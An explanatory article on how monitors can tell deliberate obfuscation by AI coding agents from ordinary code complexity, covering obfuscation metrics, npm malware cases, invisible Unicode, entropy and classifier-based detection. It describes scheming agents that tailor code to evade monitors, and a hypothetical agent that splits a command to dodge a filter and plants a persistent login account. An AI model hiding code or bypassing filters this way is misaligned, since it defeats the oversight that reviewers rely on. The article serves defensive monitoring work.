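# Telling deliberate obfuscation by an AI agent from ordinary code complexity

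## Obfuscation, complexity and intent

Obfuscation means changing a program's code so that it is harder to understand but still does the same thing. Companies obfuscate software to protect trade secrets, and criminals obfuscate malicious software to get it past scanners. A great deal of other code has benign complexity, meaning that nobody meant to hide anything but the code is hard to read because the problem is difficult, the tools are awkward, or the programmer wrote it badly. Telling the two apart matters more now that AI agents, language models that write, run and change software with little supervision, produce code for others to check. A monitor, which may be a person, an ordinary program or another model, checks the code and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

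Obfuscation is only one form of concealment, which is any deliberate hiding of what code does, whether or not the code looks obfuscated.

### One function written three ways

This Python function adds up a list of prices.

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0.0
    for p in prices:
        result = result + p
    return result
```

A more careful programmer might write it like this:

```python
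def total(prices):
    result, lost = 0.0, 0.0
    for p in prices:
        y = p - lost
        t = result + y
        lost = (t - result) - y
        result = t
    return result
```

The line that computes `lost` measures rounding error. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, and each addition can round off a small amount, which the next pass through the loop puts back. Given ten prices of 0.1, the plain loop returns 0.9999999999999999 and this version, known as compensated summation, returns 1.0. A reviewer could easily mistake the line for padding, because in school algebra it always gives zero.

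Here is an obfuscated version:

```python
def total(a):
    r = 0.0
    for k in a:
        r = getattr(r, "__dda__"[::-1])(k)
    return r
```

This is the same plain loop, with the same rounding error but without the helpful names. Instead of a plus sign, the code stores Python's internal name for addition spelled backwards, reverses it at runtime, and uses the result to look up the operation.

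Three separate questions apply to each version: whether someone transformed the code to make it harder to read, what it does, and why its author wrote it this way. Only the backwards-spelling version is disguised, yet it only adds prices. The compensated version has the most puzzling arithmetic, but also the best reason for it. The code doesn't show why someone would spell addition backwards. The author might be setting a puzzle, protecting a product, or testing whether reviewers notice.

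### What obfuscation adds

The standard vocabulary comes from *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997), which describes how to protect Java programs from reverse engineering by rivals. It defines an obfuscating transformation as one that turns a program P into a program P′ with the same observable behaviour. Observable behaviour is defined loosely, as what the user experiences, so P′ may create files or send messages over the internet that P never did, as long as the user does not notice. This looseness doesn't matter to a firm guarding an algorithm, but someone checking an agent's work needs a definition that also covers effects the user cannot see, because the main worry is the payload, the part of a program that carries out a hidden action.

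Collberg and his co-authors judged transformations by four measures. One is potency, the added difficulty for a human reader, which they defined as E(P′) / E(P) − 1. P and P′ are the program before and after the transformation, and E is a measure of complexity, such as the number of branching decisions. By that measure, a transformation that increases the number of branches from 20 to 50 has a potency of 1.5.

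The formula needs the original program, which a monitor seldom has. It also uses complexity measures that software engineers devised to keep ordinary code readable, so a high score for E is equally consistent with benign complexity. It can also miss obvious disguise. Each version of `total` contains one loop and no other branch, so the backwards spelling has a potency of zero when complexity is measured by counting branches. *Breaking Abstractions and Unstructuring Data Structures*, by the same three authors, concedes that comments, strings and names hold much valuable information about a program, though no metric's formula counts them.

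Resilience is how well a transformation resists automatic tools that try to undo it. It depends on how much work it takes to write such a tool and how much time and memory the tool needs. A pointless test of whether 5 equals 2 has almost no resilience, because simple software can find and delete it. Removing variable names is irreversible, because the names are no longer in the program. In the obfuscated `total`, a tool can immediately restore the reversed string but can't recover the word `prices`.

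Cost is the extra running time and memory that an obfuscation adds. Renaming variables adds neither. At the high end, an obfuscator can translate part of a program into instructions for an invented machine and ship an interpreter with it. Collberg and colleagues expected each layer of interpretation to slow that part about tenfold.

Stealth is how well the altered code blends in with the code around it, and it is probably the property that matters most to a monitor. The backwards spelling would be easy to spot in a tidy accounting program but hard to spot in a file of machine-generated code. Stealth can conflict with potency, because the transformations that confuse a reader most tend to look least like ordinary programming. Steganography is an extreme form of stealth that hides a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that no one suspects the message exists.

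*Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023) reports that there is no universally accepted method for defining or quantifying potency, resilience or stealth, and *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) criticises how differently researchers have interpreted all three. These measures are good for describing what a piece of obfuscation achieves but much less useful for detecting it.

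### Difficulty that nobody intended

The classic account of software complexity is Brooks's *No Silver Bullet* (1986), which divides the difficulties of software into essential and accidental. Essential difficulty is inherent in the interlocking data, relationships and operations that a program has to get right. Accidental difficulty comes from the way people currently produce software, for instance with a clumsy language or a slow machine. Brooks also described complexity that other systems impose. For example, a program that reads a bank's old file format has to handle the format's oddities, and redesigning the program alone cannot remove them.

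Compensated summation is hard to read because of how machines store numbers, so its difficulty is accidental in Brooks's sense, but it is justified. Obfuscation also adds only accidental difficulty, since the task stays the same. It therefore helps for a reviewer to ask what benefit the difficulty brings: accuracy, speed, compatibility with something else, or nothing. This test can fail, because a reviewer who doesn't know about rounding error will see no benefit in compensated summation, and a skilled deceiver can claim a plausible benefit for obfuscated code.

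Brooks also traced security trapdoors to complexity, which gives a program states that nobody pictured. Code can therefore contain a dangerous flaw even when its author was not trying to hide anything.

### Four combinations

Code can be plain or obfuscated, and either kind can be harmless or harmful. All four combinations have appeared on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers install packages of code.

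| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | `@univerjs/sheets-filter-ui` | `postmark-mcp`, version 1.0.16 |
| Obfuscated | `@univerjs-pro/exchange-client` | the "Koalemos" packages |

The two harmless packages come from Univer, which makes a spreadsheet framework. *Breaking AppSec Myths* (2026), by analysts at the security company JFrog, describes both. The analysts found the "pro" packages obfuscated and compared them with Univer's readable ones. They concluded from the publisher's identity and its other packages that Univer was protecting the code of its pro features.

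Koalemos is JFrog's name for malware that it found in 11 packages. Installing one of them automatically ran an obfuscated script, which sent the computer's name, operating system and network address to a remote server. The script then started a second obfuscated file. That file displayed a fake npm error message and opened a channel that let the attacker run any code on the machine.

The `postmark-mcp` package, which connected AI assistants to an email service, stole email without any obfuscation. Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, reported that the only change in version 1.0.16 was a single line that added a hidden recipient to every outgoing email. Any programmer could have read the line, which was harmful because of whose address it contained. Postmark, the email company whose name the package borrowed, said that the impostor had built up trust over 15 versions before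 adding the line.

A monitor that reacted to obfuscation alone would have stopped Univer's product along with Koalemos, and let the email thief through.

### Encoding, indirection and split payloads

Three methods recur in harmful code often enough that a reader should know them by sight.

Encoding rewrites text or data in another notation, such as Base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, explains that this hides strings that would otherwise help defenders discover the code. The result looks like a long, meaningless string with a decoding step nearby. Many legitimate programs store images this way, so the test is how the program uses the decoded content, above all whether it runs it.

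Indirection means reaching a function, file or address through intermediate steps instead of naming it. The obfuscated `total` performs addition this way. Analysts often judge what a program can do from the system functions it names, and MITRE ATT&CK describes malware that hides those names and looks up the functions only while running. The visible sign is a call whose target a reader cannot identify from the code alone, but software that loads plug-ins also has such calls.

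A split payload is one divided among several files, changes or stages, each harmless when read alone. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, exposed one in xz, a compression tool used across Linux systems. One piece was in the packaged releases but not in the public source repository. Most of the payload was in the repository, in files disguised as compressed test data, and the build process joined the pieces. A reader could spot the arrangement because the release differed from its own source and included test files that none of its tests used.

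### An author who expects a reader

An AI system is scheming when it pursues an aim its overseers would reject and hides that it is doing so. Monitors then face a new kind of author, one who knows that someone will read the code and can choose how it looks. Malware writers have long had some of this freedom. Xu, Zhang and Zhu, in *The Power of Obfuscation Techniques in Malicious JavaScript Code*, noted that honest firms obfuscate code to hinder human readers, while attackers do it mainly to evade automatic scanners. A coding agent can write for both audiences. It also writes the comments, the tests and the summary of the change, and it can switch to plain code if tangled code attracts attention. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, made the general point that an attacker who knows the threshold for an alarm can stay below it.

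Clean-looking code is therefore weak evidence of an agent's honesty, but real obfuscation may be stronger evidence against an agent than against a software company. Univer had paying customers and competitors to consider, whereas an agent working in its employer's own repository has no obvious trade secret to keep from the employer's reviewers. The agent may, however, have copied in compressed or generated code for ordinary reasons.

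Proof that an agent concealed something does not establish what it was trying to achieve. An agent told to repair a broken build might find that a filter blocks a command it tries to use, so it writes the command in fragments that the filter does not recognise, and the build works. A second agent might make the same repair and also use the same trick to add an account through which it can log in after the job is over. The fragments might look identical. The first agent pursued the aim its overseers gave it by means they would have refused, while the second pursued an aim of its own, which is scheming in the full sense. Both cases should raise an alarm, but they need different fixes, and the best clue within the code is whether the hidden part serves the assignment or is made to keep working after the assignment ends.

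### Why no detector can be perfect

No program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it does harm. This follows from a theorem that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In modern terms, if some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

Cohen's argument about viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs, shows why. Suppose a perfect virus detector exists. Someone can then write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other files only if the result is "not a virus". If the detector returns "virus", the program infects nothing. If it returns "not a virus", the program infects other files. Both results are wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

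Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gives another argument that perfect virus detection is impossible. He takes an arbitrary program, confines its file changes to a scratch area so that it cannot infect anything itself, and adds an infection step at the end. The result acts as a virus only if the original program finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program.

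These proofs concern a program's behaviour. They don't apply to facts about its text, such as whether a file contains a particular string, which a simple search can settle. The theorem also doesn't cover intent, because intent is not a property of the program. The line that stole email from users of `postmark-mcp` could be a legitimate record-keeping feature in a company's own mail system, with the company's own address in it. Cohen similarly noted that a compiler, which translates source code for a machine, meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself.

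Detectors can still be useful despite these proofs, which rule out only a detector that always gives an answer and is never wrong. Evans stresses that a detector can still be right nearly all the time. Cohen showed that for any particular virus there is a scheme that catches it, though for any particular scheme there is also a virus that evades it. Someone reviewing an agent's code, unlike a virus scanner, can also send back whatever they cannot follow and ask for a plainer version. They will send back some honest work too, but Rice's theorem does not rule out erring on that side.

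### What a signal is worth

Since some errors are unavoidable, a monitor needs a way to decide how much weight to give each signal. Cohen observed that an event that is rare in normal use carries a lot of information when it occurs. The likelihood ratio makes this exact by measuring how many times more often a signal appears in harmful code than in harmless code. A signal that is equally common in both has a ratio of one, so it is not evidence of harm even if it looks suspicious.

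It is easy to mistake the rate of obfuscation in malicious scripts for the whole ratio. Xu and colleagues examined 100 malicious scripts by hand and found obfuscation in 71. More than 15 of 20 antivirus products had already caught each of these scripts. The figure also doesn't measure how often harmless scripts use obfuscation, though Xu and colleagues found obfuscation on the front page of Yahoo.

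A monitor's alarm is a signal whose likelihood ratio is the detection rate (the share of harmful items it flags) divided by the false positive rate (the share of harmless items it flags). How much to trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful. When harmful code is rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones, which makes precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, low. For example, JFrog looked at packages on npm and its Python counterpart, PyPI, that were made with several popular obfuscators, and most of them appeared to be harmless.

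## Measuring whether code has been obfuscated

A monitor has to recognise obfuscation before it can weigh it as evidence. Software can do much of this without running the code. It can measure how evenly a string uses its characters, count how often a program branches, examine the structure of its syntax, and search for invisible characters.

### Entropy

Ordinary text uses a few letters very often and most others rarely. Encoding and encryption usually even this out, and Shannon entropy measures how even the mixture is:

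H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string made up of one particular character, and the sum covers every character that occurs. The result, in bits per character, is 0 for a string that repeats a single character and highest when all the characters in the string are equally common.

The phrase `see the tree` has 12 characters: five e's, two t's, two spaces, and one each of s, h and r. The e's contribute 5/12 × log₂(12/5), or 0.526 bits. The t's and spaces add 0.862 and the three single letters 0.896, so the Shannon entropy H is 2.28 bits per character. In Base64 the phrase becomes `c2VlIHRoZSB0cmVl`. Three of these characters (c, V and l) occur twice and ten occur once, which raises H to 3.63.

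The entropy of a string that draws on k different characters cannot exceed log₂ k bits per character, so the maximum is 4 for hexadecimal, which has 16 digits, and 6 for Base64, which has 64 symbols. A string of n characters contains at most n different ones, so its entropy also cannot exceed log₂ n. The encoded phrase has 16 characters, which limits it to 4. The ordinary word `uncopyrightable`, which has 15 letters and repeats none of them, scores 3.91, higher than the encoded phrase. No threshold can separate encoded strings from ordinary ones at this length, so a monitor does better to ignore strings this short or to compare each string only with others of similar length.

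Long strings give a clearer result, but the score depends on the encoding. In Veracode's *Using Entropy to Identify Obfuscated Malicious Code*, a paragraph of placeholder Latin scored 4.18 as plain text, 5.32 in Base64, and 6.11 when encrypted with the RC4 cipher. A cipher that always replaces a given character with the same substitute left the score at 4.18, because each substitute appears as often as the character it replaces. URL encoding, which can write each character as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits, lowered the score to 3.09. A monitor that looks only for high entropy would miss both of these, as well as any amount of encrypted data written in hexadecimal. Unusually low scores are therefore worth checking too.

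For compiled programs, entropy is measured per byte and can't exceed 8 bits. One hundred programs from a Windows XP system folder averaged 5.10 bits per byte in blocks of 256 bytes, compared with 4.35 for plain text files. Packing a program means compressing or encrypting it and attaching a short routine that restores it at runtime. Packed copies of the same programs averaged 6.80, and copies encrypted with PGP, a file-encryption program, averaged 7.18. Encrypted bytes look random, but their average is well below 8 because a block of 256 random bytes repeats some values and leaves others out, which gives it an expected entropy of about 7.17. Short strings score low for the same reason. A threshold set for one block size therefore doesn't suit another.

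Encrypted data has high entropy, but so does compressed data, including most image files and archives. Obfuscated programs can also have low entropy. *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2020) reports on 50,000 malicious Windows programs with entropy below 7 both overall and in every section. The researchers ran each program to check whether it wrote code to memory and then executed it, and found that more than 30% were packed. Some malware authors lower the entropy by padding encrypted data with repeated bytes. The researchers also trained classifiers on all the features that earlier work had proposed for detecting packing without running the program, but the classifiers could not reliably tell whether a low-entropy program was packed. The 30% figure applies only to malware chosen for its low entropy, but it is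 high enough that a low score should not be treated as a clean result.

### Branching

Cyclomatic complexity, the best-known measure of how tangled a program is, counts decisions. It treats a program as a flow graph, in which each node is a block of code that runs straight through and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. The formula is M = E − N + 2P, where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes, and P the number of separate graphs, which is one for a single function. The plain version of `total`, the function that adds up prices, has this graph:

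```
start -> test
test  -> add       (another price is left)
add   -> test
test  -> return    (no prices are left)
```

With four edges and four nodes, M is 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. If an obfuscator inserts a test of whether 5 equals 2 before the addition, and a block of dead code that would run only if the test passed, the graph gains two nodes and three edges, and M rises to 3.

The backwards-spelling version of `total` still has a cyclomatic complexity of 2, because its control-flow graph is the same. The score can also be high for readable code, such as a function that uses 30 branches to match 30 country codes to their currencies. Experiments in which programmers answer questions about code have generally found only a weak link between cyclomatic complexity and how much trouble the programmers have.

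Analysts still use the count to decide where to look. *Obfuscation Detection* (Blazytko, 2021) provides a tool that marks the most complex tenth of the functions in a compiled program. Its documentation lists obfuscation as one possible cause of this complexity, along with network protocols and routines that pass each incoming request to the right handler. Because the tool marks a fixed share, it will mark some functions even in a program with no obfuscation. This suits an analyst who has already decided to reverse-engineer the program, but the tool would be poor at detecting whether a program has been obfuscated.

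Language models may not raise cyclomatic complexity at all when they obfuscate code. De Tomasi, Di Sipio and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity by Obfuscation*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4 Turbo to obfuscate 30 Python functions, such as sorting routines and a palindrome checker. On average, cyclomatic complexity fell by 0.91 when the prompt contained no examples and by 0.66 when it did. However, the rewritten functions passed only 13% of their tests without examples and 50% with them. Larger drops in complexity tended to go with lower pass rates, so some of the simplification probably came from removing branches the functions needed. Current models make far fewer such mistakes, and the experiment cannot show whether they would also simplify the code. Still, the results give monitors a reason not to expect disguised code to look more complex.

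De Tomasi and colleagues proposed a score, semantic elasticity, that counts a fall in complexity as much as a rise. It multiplies the size of the change in complexity by the square of the test pass rate, then divides by the ratio of the new code's length to the old code's. A rewrite that lowers complexity from 5 to 2, passes every test and stays the same length scores 3. If it passes only half the tests, it scores 0.75.

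The same experiment also measured the entropy of names, on the theory that higher entropy means less meaningful names. But the formula uses only how often each name occurs, so replacing `prices` with `a` throughout a function doesn't change the entropy.

### Classifiers built on the syntax tree

Before a computer can run source code, a program called a parser turns it into a syntax tree, which records how the parts fit together. In the plain version of `total`, the line `result = result + p` becomes an assignment with two branches, the name `result` and an addition, which has its own branches for `result` and `p`. The obfuscated version replaces the addition with a call to a function, which it obtains through another call that takes a reversed string as one of its arguments. The two versions therefore have different syntax trees, even though their flow graphs are identical.

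A classifier takes features of such a tree and returns a label or a score. Researchers train it on labelled files, and it learns which features are more common in each group. The best-documented examples deal with JavaScript, the language of web pages, where the main difficulty is minification. Minifying code shrinks it so that it downloads faster, mostly by deleting spaces and comments and shortening names. This makes the code nearly unreadable, even though that isn't the purpose.

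*NOFUS* (Kaplan, Livshits and colleagues, 2011) describes an early classifier that separates obfuscated code from other code, whether or not it is harmful. Each feature is a piece of text from an expression or a variable declaration, and the classifier checks only whether the file contains it. A statistical test selects the features most closely associated with one label, and the best version used only 100 of them. These included `document.write`, which inserts text into a web page, and the name `xxteadecrypt`. The classifier combines the probabilities for the features it finds into a score between 0 and 1.

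The researchers had 563 obfuscated files and 3,954 plain ones. The obfuscated files were wrappers around malicious code that an earlier detector had caught, and the plain files came from Firefox extensions. They trained a classifier on a random quarter of the files and tested it on the rest, and did this nine times. It labelled about 1% of plain files obfuscated and missed about 5% of obfuscated ones. These rates don't measure how well the tool would detect harmful code.

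Kaplan and colleagues then ran the classifier on other collections of files. Of nearly 8,000 files from the 50 most popular websites, only three scored above 0.5, far fewer than the 80 or so that a 1% error rate would produce on plain files alone. The researchers thought big sites might avoid obfuscation so as not to trigger virus scanners, or the classifier might be missing cases. Among some 4,500 files from Windows desktop widgets, 21 scored above 0.9. Most if not all of these were false alarms, on code that performed encryption or handled Base64. Such code contains the same expressions as a decoding routine in an obfuscated file because it does the same job, though not to hide code.

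Skolka, Staicu and Pradel (2019), in *Anything to Hide?*, replaced the list of features with a neural network that takes the whole tree as input. The network applies a small detector across the tree's branches and combines the results into a label. The researchers trained it on human-written scripts that they had run through popular minifiers and five obfuscators. On new files made the same way, it distinguished obfuscated code from other code with 99.96% accuracy.

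Two additions produced nearly all of the classifier's improvement over a mediocre result. Because a parser normally discards spacing, the researchers marked each place where two neighbouring pieces of code had no space between them. They also recorded the length of every name. Without these additions, accuracy was 75.43%, in a test where guessing would give 50%. Much of the classifier's accuracy therefore depended on layout, which any code formatter can quickly change.

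Five experienced developers checked the classifier on scripts from real websites, judging 100 for signs of any transformation and another 100 for obfuscation. The classifier had flagged half of each batch. It missed some transformed scripts, 13% by the researchers' count, and wrongly called 2% obfuscated. The sample was too small to estimate how much obfuscation the classifier missed. If 1% of the unflagged scripts were obfuscated, a batch of 50 would probably contain none of them. Yet that 1% would be about 4,200 scripts, more than the 2,842 that the classifier found.

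Moog, Demmel and colleagues returned to explicit features in *Statically Detecting JavaScript Obfuscation and Minification Techniques in the Wild*. They split each script's syntax tree into overlapping runs of four elements and added hand-picked measures, such as average name length, characters per line, and how often the code uses `a["b"]` where `a.b` would work. One classifier labels a script regular, minified or obfuscated, and a second identifies the techniques used. The researchers transformed each of 21,000 regular scripts in ten ways. The first classifier was 99.41% accurate on the files held back for testing, and it recognised 99.52% of scripts from an obfuscator not used in its training.

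The two later studies found these shares on real sites and in npm packages:

| Scripts | Study | Minified or obfuscated | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 most popular websites | Skolka and colleagues | 38.5% | 0.67% |
| 10,000 most popular websites | Moog and colleagues | 68.6% | 0.40% |
| 10,000 most downloaded npm packages | Moog and colleagues | 8.7% | 0.25% |

The gap between 38.5% and 68.6% comes mostly from which files each team counted. Moog and colleagues found that the thousand most popular sites transform almost 80% of their code, compared with about 65% for sites near rank 100,000. They also accepted files of up to 2 megabytes, while the earlier study stopped at 40 kilobytes. When they downloaded minified copies of 120 popular libraries, 87 were larger than 40 kilobytes.

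For someone checking an agent's work, the npm figure is the most useful of the three. Programmers have little reason to minify server code, because nobody has to download it to view a page. So a minified file in a folder of hand-written source code is more surprising than the same file on a website, and an obfuscated one is more surprising still.

The high accuracies come from files that the researchers had transformed themselves. Malware is harder to classify. Moog and colleagues ran their classifier on three collections of malicious scripts, and it labeled 29%, 66% and 73% of the scripts as transformed. They then read 100 of the scripts it had labeled as regular and found that only 25 were. In 57, the malware's author had replaced the names with random ones but left the structure alone. The other 18 contained unreadable strings that the script turned into code and ran, and the researchers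 could not decide how to classify them. An attacker can also hide a small obfuscated payload in a large amount of ordinary code, so that the file as a whole looks regular. Scoring each function or each change separately would make this harder, but shorter pieces give a classifier less information.

### Characters that reviewers cannot see

Some characters show up in no measure of complexity and on no reviewer's screen. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes controls that switch the direction of text, so that an English name can appear correctly within an Arabic sentence. Boucher and Anderson, in *Trojan Source*, demonstrated that such controls can make source code look different to a person and to a compiler. The Rust Blog's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021), a warning to users of the Rust programming language, has an example that appears on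 screen like this:

```rust
if access_level != "user" { // Check if admin
```

A reviewer sees an access check that lets in everyone except ordinary users, followed by a comment. Hidden control characters have rearranged the display, and the compiler reads the comment as part of the string in the check. No access level matches that longer string, so the check lets in ordinary users too.

Rust's maintainers searched every version of every package in the language's public registry, up to October 2021, for bidirectional control characters, which can make code appear in a different order from the one the compiler reads. Only five packages contained them, and none was malicious. A monitor that flagged these characters would have had a false positive rate close to zero, but all its alarms would have been false. The check is still worth having, since reviewing five packages takes almost no effort.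 The Rust compiler has rejected such code by default since version 1.56.1. *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023) recommends that code editors make these characters visible, along with letters from different alphabets that look alike.

The problem also arises when coding agents ask for permission to run a command, as many do. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that the person supervising the agent might approve a command that differs from the one shown on the screen.

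Other characters are invisible. *Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026) traces a series of attacks that use them, from npm packages in March 2025 to a wave in March 2026 that affected at least 151 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The malicious code sits between two quotation marks that seem to enclose nothing, and a short routine nearby turns the invisible characters back into code and runs it. A reader can recognise the pattern because that routine does elaborate work on what looks like an empty string, and because the file is much larger than its visible text would explain.

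Measuring entropy does little to reveal code hidden in invisible characters. Each character stands for one byte of the hidden code, so the string has the same entropy as the code would have in plain view. A search for the characters finds them at once if it covers the right ones. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 characters that Unicode classes as controls or formatting and found 130 that had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a spreadsheet file. A scanner limited to those 235 would have missed the 2026 attacks, which used variation selectors, a different class of characters that adjust the appearance of the character before them.

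Many emoji end in a variation selector, so a single one after a heart symbol is normal, but several hundred in a row inside a string are very hard to explain innocently. Direction controls are legitimate in a file of Arabic or Hebrew translations, but much less so in the middle of a condition. With rules like these, invisible characters are probably the strongest sign of concealment that a monitor can find from text alone. Their absence is little evidence against obfuscation, because attackers can easily obfuscate code without them.

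### Identifying the tool

Obfuscators and minifiers leave patterns in their output that a classifier can learn. For example, the JavaScript obfuscator jfogs names variables `$fog$` followed by a number. Skolka and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of their five obfuscators, and each was at least 99.68% accurate on test files. On the web, 2,551 scripts resembled the output of one free tool, the DaftLogic Obfuscator, which turns a whole script into a string and decodes it at runtime. No script matched two tools, and roughly 150 scripts flagged by the general classifier matched none of the five. Those scripts may have been obfuscated with other tools or by hand.

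The techniques used to transform a script can help indicate whether it is malicious, even when the tool is unknown. Moog and colleagues compared transformed scripts from malware with those from popular websites and npm packages. Their classifier's average confidence that a script had randomised names was between 25% and 37% for malware and about 6% for the harmless code. Its average confidence that a script had disguised strings was 17% to 21% for malware and about 3% for the harmless code. Among transformed scripts, both techniques therefore appear to be roughly four to six times more common in malware. This ratio is rough because it is based on a classifier's confidence rather than a count, and the malware dates from 2015 to 2017. Simple minification was more typical of harmless code.

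A positive result shows that something transformed the code, and often which tool did it. The reviewer can then look for that tool in the project's build instructions. If a minifier is listed, running it on the readable source with the same settings should reproduce the file, and any difference needs an explanation. Many obfuscators choose names at random, so their output may not match exactly. If the tool isn't listed, the reviewer can ask the person or agent who submitted the change for the original source.

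## Why obfuscated code is often harmless

How suspicious a reviewer should be of an obfuscated file depends on how often honest programmers obfuscate the same kind of code, and some of them do it routinely.

### Who obfuscates honestly

The most common reason is speed: most popular websites minify their scripts so that visitors can download them faster.

Other programmers do want to hide their code. JavaScript and Python programs usually reach customers as source code, so a company that sells one also hands over the code. CKEditor, which makes a text editor for web pages, publishes an obfuscated npm package with a legal notice about its protected code. When analysts at JFrog find a package like this, they check its licence, publisher and download count before trying to undo the obfuscation. Game companies obfuscate and pack their programs to hinder cheating and reverse engineering.

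Sellers also obfuscate licence checks, since a customer could easily delete a check written in plain code. The obfuscator js-confuser can lock a script so that it runs only on certain web domains or within certain dates. A reviewer has good reason to be wary of such locks, because malware also checks where it is running before it acts.

Some sites hide email addresses from programs that collect them for spammers. A page might contain this:

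```javascript
const user = "info", host = "example.org";
link.href = "mailto:" + user + "@" + host;
```

A web page can store a contact email address in pieces and use code to assemble it into a link. A program that searches the page for complete addresses finds none, but a visitor can still click the link to email the site. Malware can assemble the address of an attacker's server in the same way. A site's owner may not know about the obfuscation, because it can arrive in code from an outside supplier.

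### The likelihood ratio

Researchers at Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, searched malicious JavaScript files for the output of five packing tools. They found it in at least 25% of the files, according to ITPro's *A quarter of all malicious JavaScript is obfuscated*. They also found obfuscation on 0.5% of the 20,000 most popular websites. If these were the shares of harmful and harmless scripts that are obfuscated, the likelihood ratio would be:

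25% / 0.5% = 50

Finding obfuscation would then make the odds that a script is harmful 50 times higher. These figures are only illustrative, because one counts files and the other counts websites, which may each have dozens of scripts, and the 25% excludes malware obfuscated with other tools.

Plain code would be much weaker evidence of harmlessness than obfuscation would be of harm. On the same figures, 75% of harmful scripts and 99.5% of harmless ones are not obfuscated, a ratio of about 0.75, so a lack of obfuscation would lower the odds of harm by only about a quarter.

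The ratio falls quickly where more harmless scripts are obfuscated. It would be 5 if 5% of them were obfuscated and 1 if 25% were, in which case obfuscation would not be evidence either way.

Measured ratios are often much lower than 50. Moog and colleagues ran one classifier on malware and on ordinary scripts. Their figures imply that transformed (minified or obfuscated) scripts are 3.3 to 8.4 times as common in malware as in popular npm packages, depending on the malware collection. The ratio for malware against popular websites is only 0.4 to 1.1, so a transformed script on a website is little or no evidence of harm.

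The best figures for Windows programs concern packing. In *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues examined files that a security company had collected from customers around the world between 2015 and 2018. About 75% of the malicious programs were packed, but so were up to 50% of the harmless ones. They also cite Rahbarinia and colleagues' study of three million software downloads in 2014, in which 58% of malicious files and 54% of harmless ones used known packers.

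| Signal and comparison | Harmful | Harmless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated script (illustrative) | 25% | 0.5% | 50 |
| Transformed script, against npm packages | 29–73% | 8.7% | 3.3–8.4 |
| Transformed script, against popular websites | 29–73% | 68.6% | 0.4–1.1 |
| Packed Windows program, security company's customers | 75% | up to 50% | 1.5 or more |
| Packed Windows program, 2014 downloads | 58% | 54% | 1.07 |

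The specific packer used can be better evidence of malware than packing alone. Over half of the 69 packers in the 2014 downloads appeared in both malicious and harmless software, but a few, such as NSPack and Molebox, appeared only in malware.

### What malware classifiers learn from packing

Packing hides most of a program's contents until it runs, yet researchers have reported high accuracy for malware classifiers that never run the program. Many experts suspected these classifiers were just detecting packing. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this in a 2020 study.

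The researchers collected 50,724 Windows programs, of which 33,681 were malicious and packed, 12,647 harmless and packed, and 4,396 harmless and unpacked. They labeled programs as malicious or harmless using antivirus products, a research dataset and a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running suspicious programs), and discarded any program on which these sources disagreed. They then ran the whole collection through nine widely used packers and one they had written. Some packers failed on some programs, but the process produced 341,444 more files.

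Without running the files, the researchers extracted 56,543 features from each one, such as the system functions it imports and short sequences of bytes. Their main results come from a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

In the first experiment, the researchers left packed harmless programs out of the training data. The classifier flagged 2.64% of unpacked harmless programs as malicious, but 23.40% of packed ones. The effect was far stronger with programs the researchers had packed themselves. A classifier trained on malicious programs they had packed and on unpacked harmless ones flagged 99.76% of packed harmless programs. When all the harmless programs in the training data were packed too, this fell to 16.03%.

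Adding packed harmless programs therefore helped, but it also increased false positives on unpacked ones. In the original collection, a classifier whose harmless examples were all packed flagged 16.24% of unpacked harmless programs, up from 3.18%.

Another experiment used only packed programs. The researchers trained the classifier on harmless programs from four packers and malicious programs from five others, then tested it on malicious programs from the first four and harmless programs from the other five. The classifier was right between 0.01% and 12.57% of the time, depending on how the packers were grouped, while guessing would have been right half the time. It had learned to recognise the packers and treated some of them as a sign of malware.

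A classifier could also learn to tell packed malware from packed harmless software. When the researchers trained and tested on a single packer, so that recognising the packer was no help, the classifier wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 9.9% of harmless programs and missed between 2.7% and 8.9% of malware. It used traces of the original file that packers leave intact. One useful trace was the header of a CAB file, a Windows archive format, which appeared in 6,717 harmless programs and 1,269 malicious ones. Another was the amount of initialised data, which was higher in malware than in harmless software after some packers and lower after others.

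Traces like these can separate the programs within one collection, but they reveal little about what a program does. They are also unreliable with unfamiliar packers. The researchers left each packer out of training in turn and tested on it. The false positive rate was 83.06% for kkrunchy, over 40% for two others, and below 18% for the remaining six. A classifier trained on all nine packers missed about 42% of the packed malware in the original collection. The researchers' own packer encrypted the whole program, and accuracy on its output fell to 50%, no better than guessing, once they removed file size and overall entropy and chose the other features from a balanced set.

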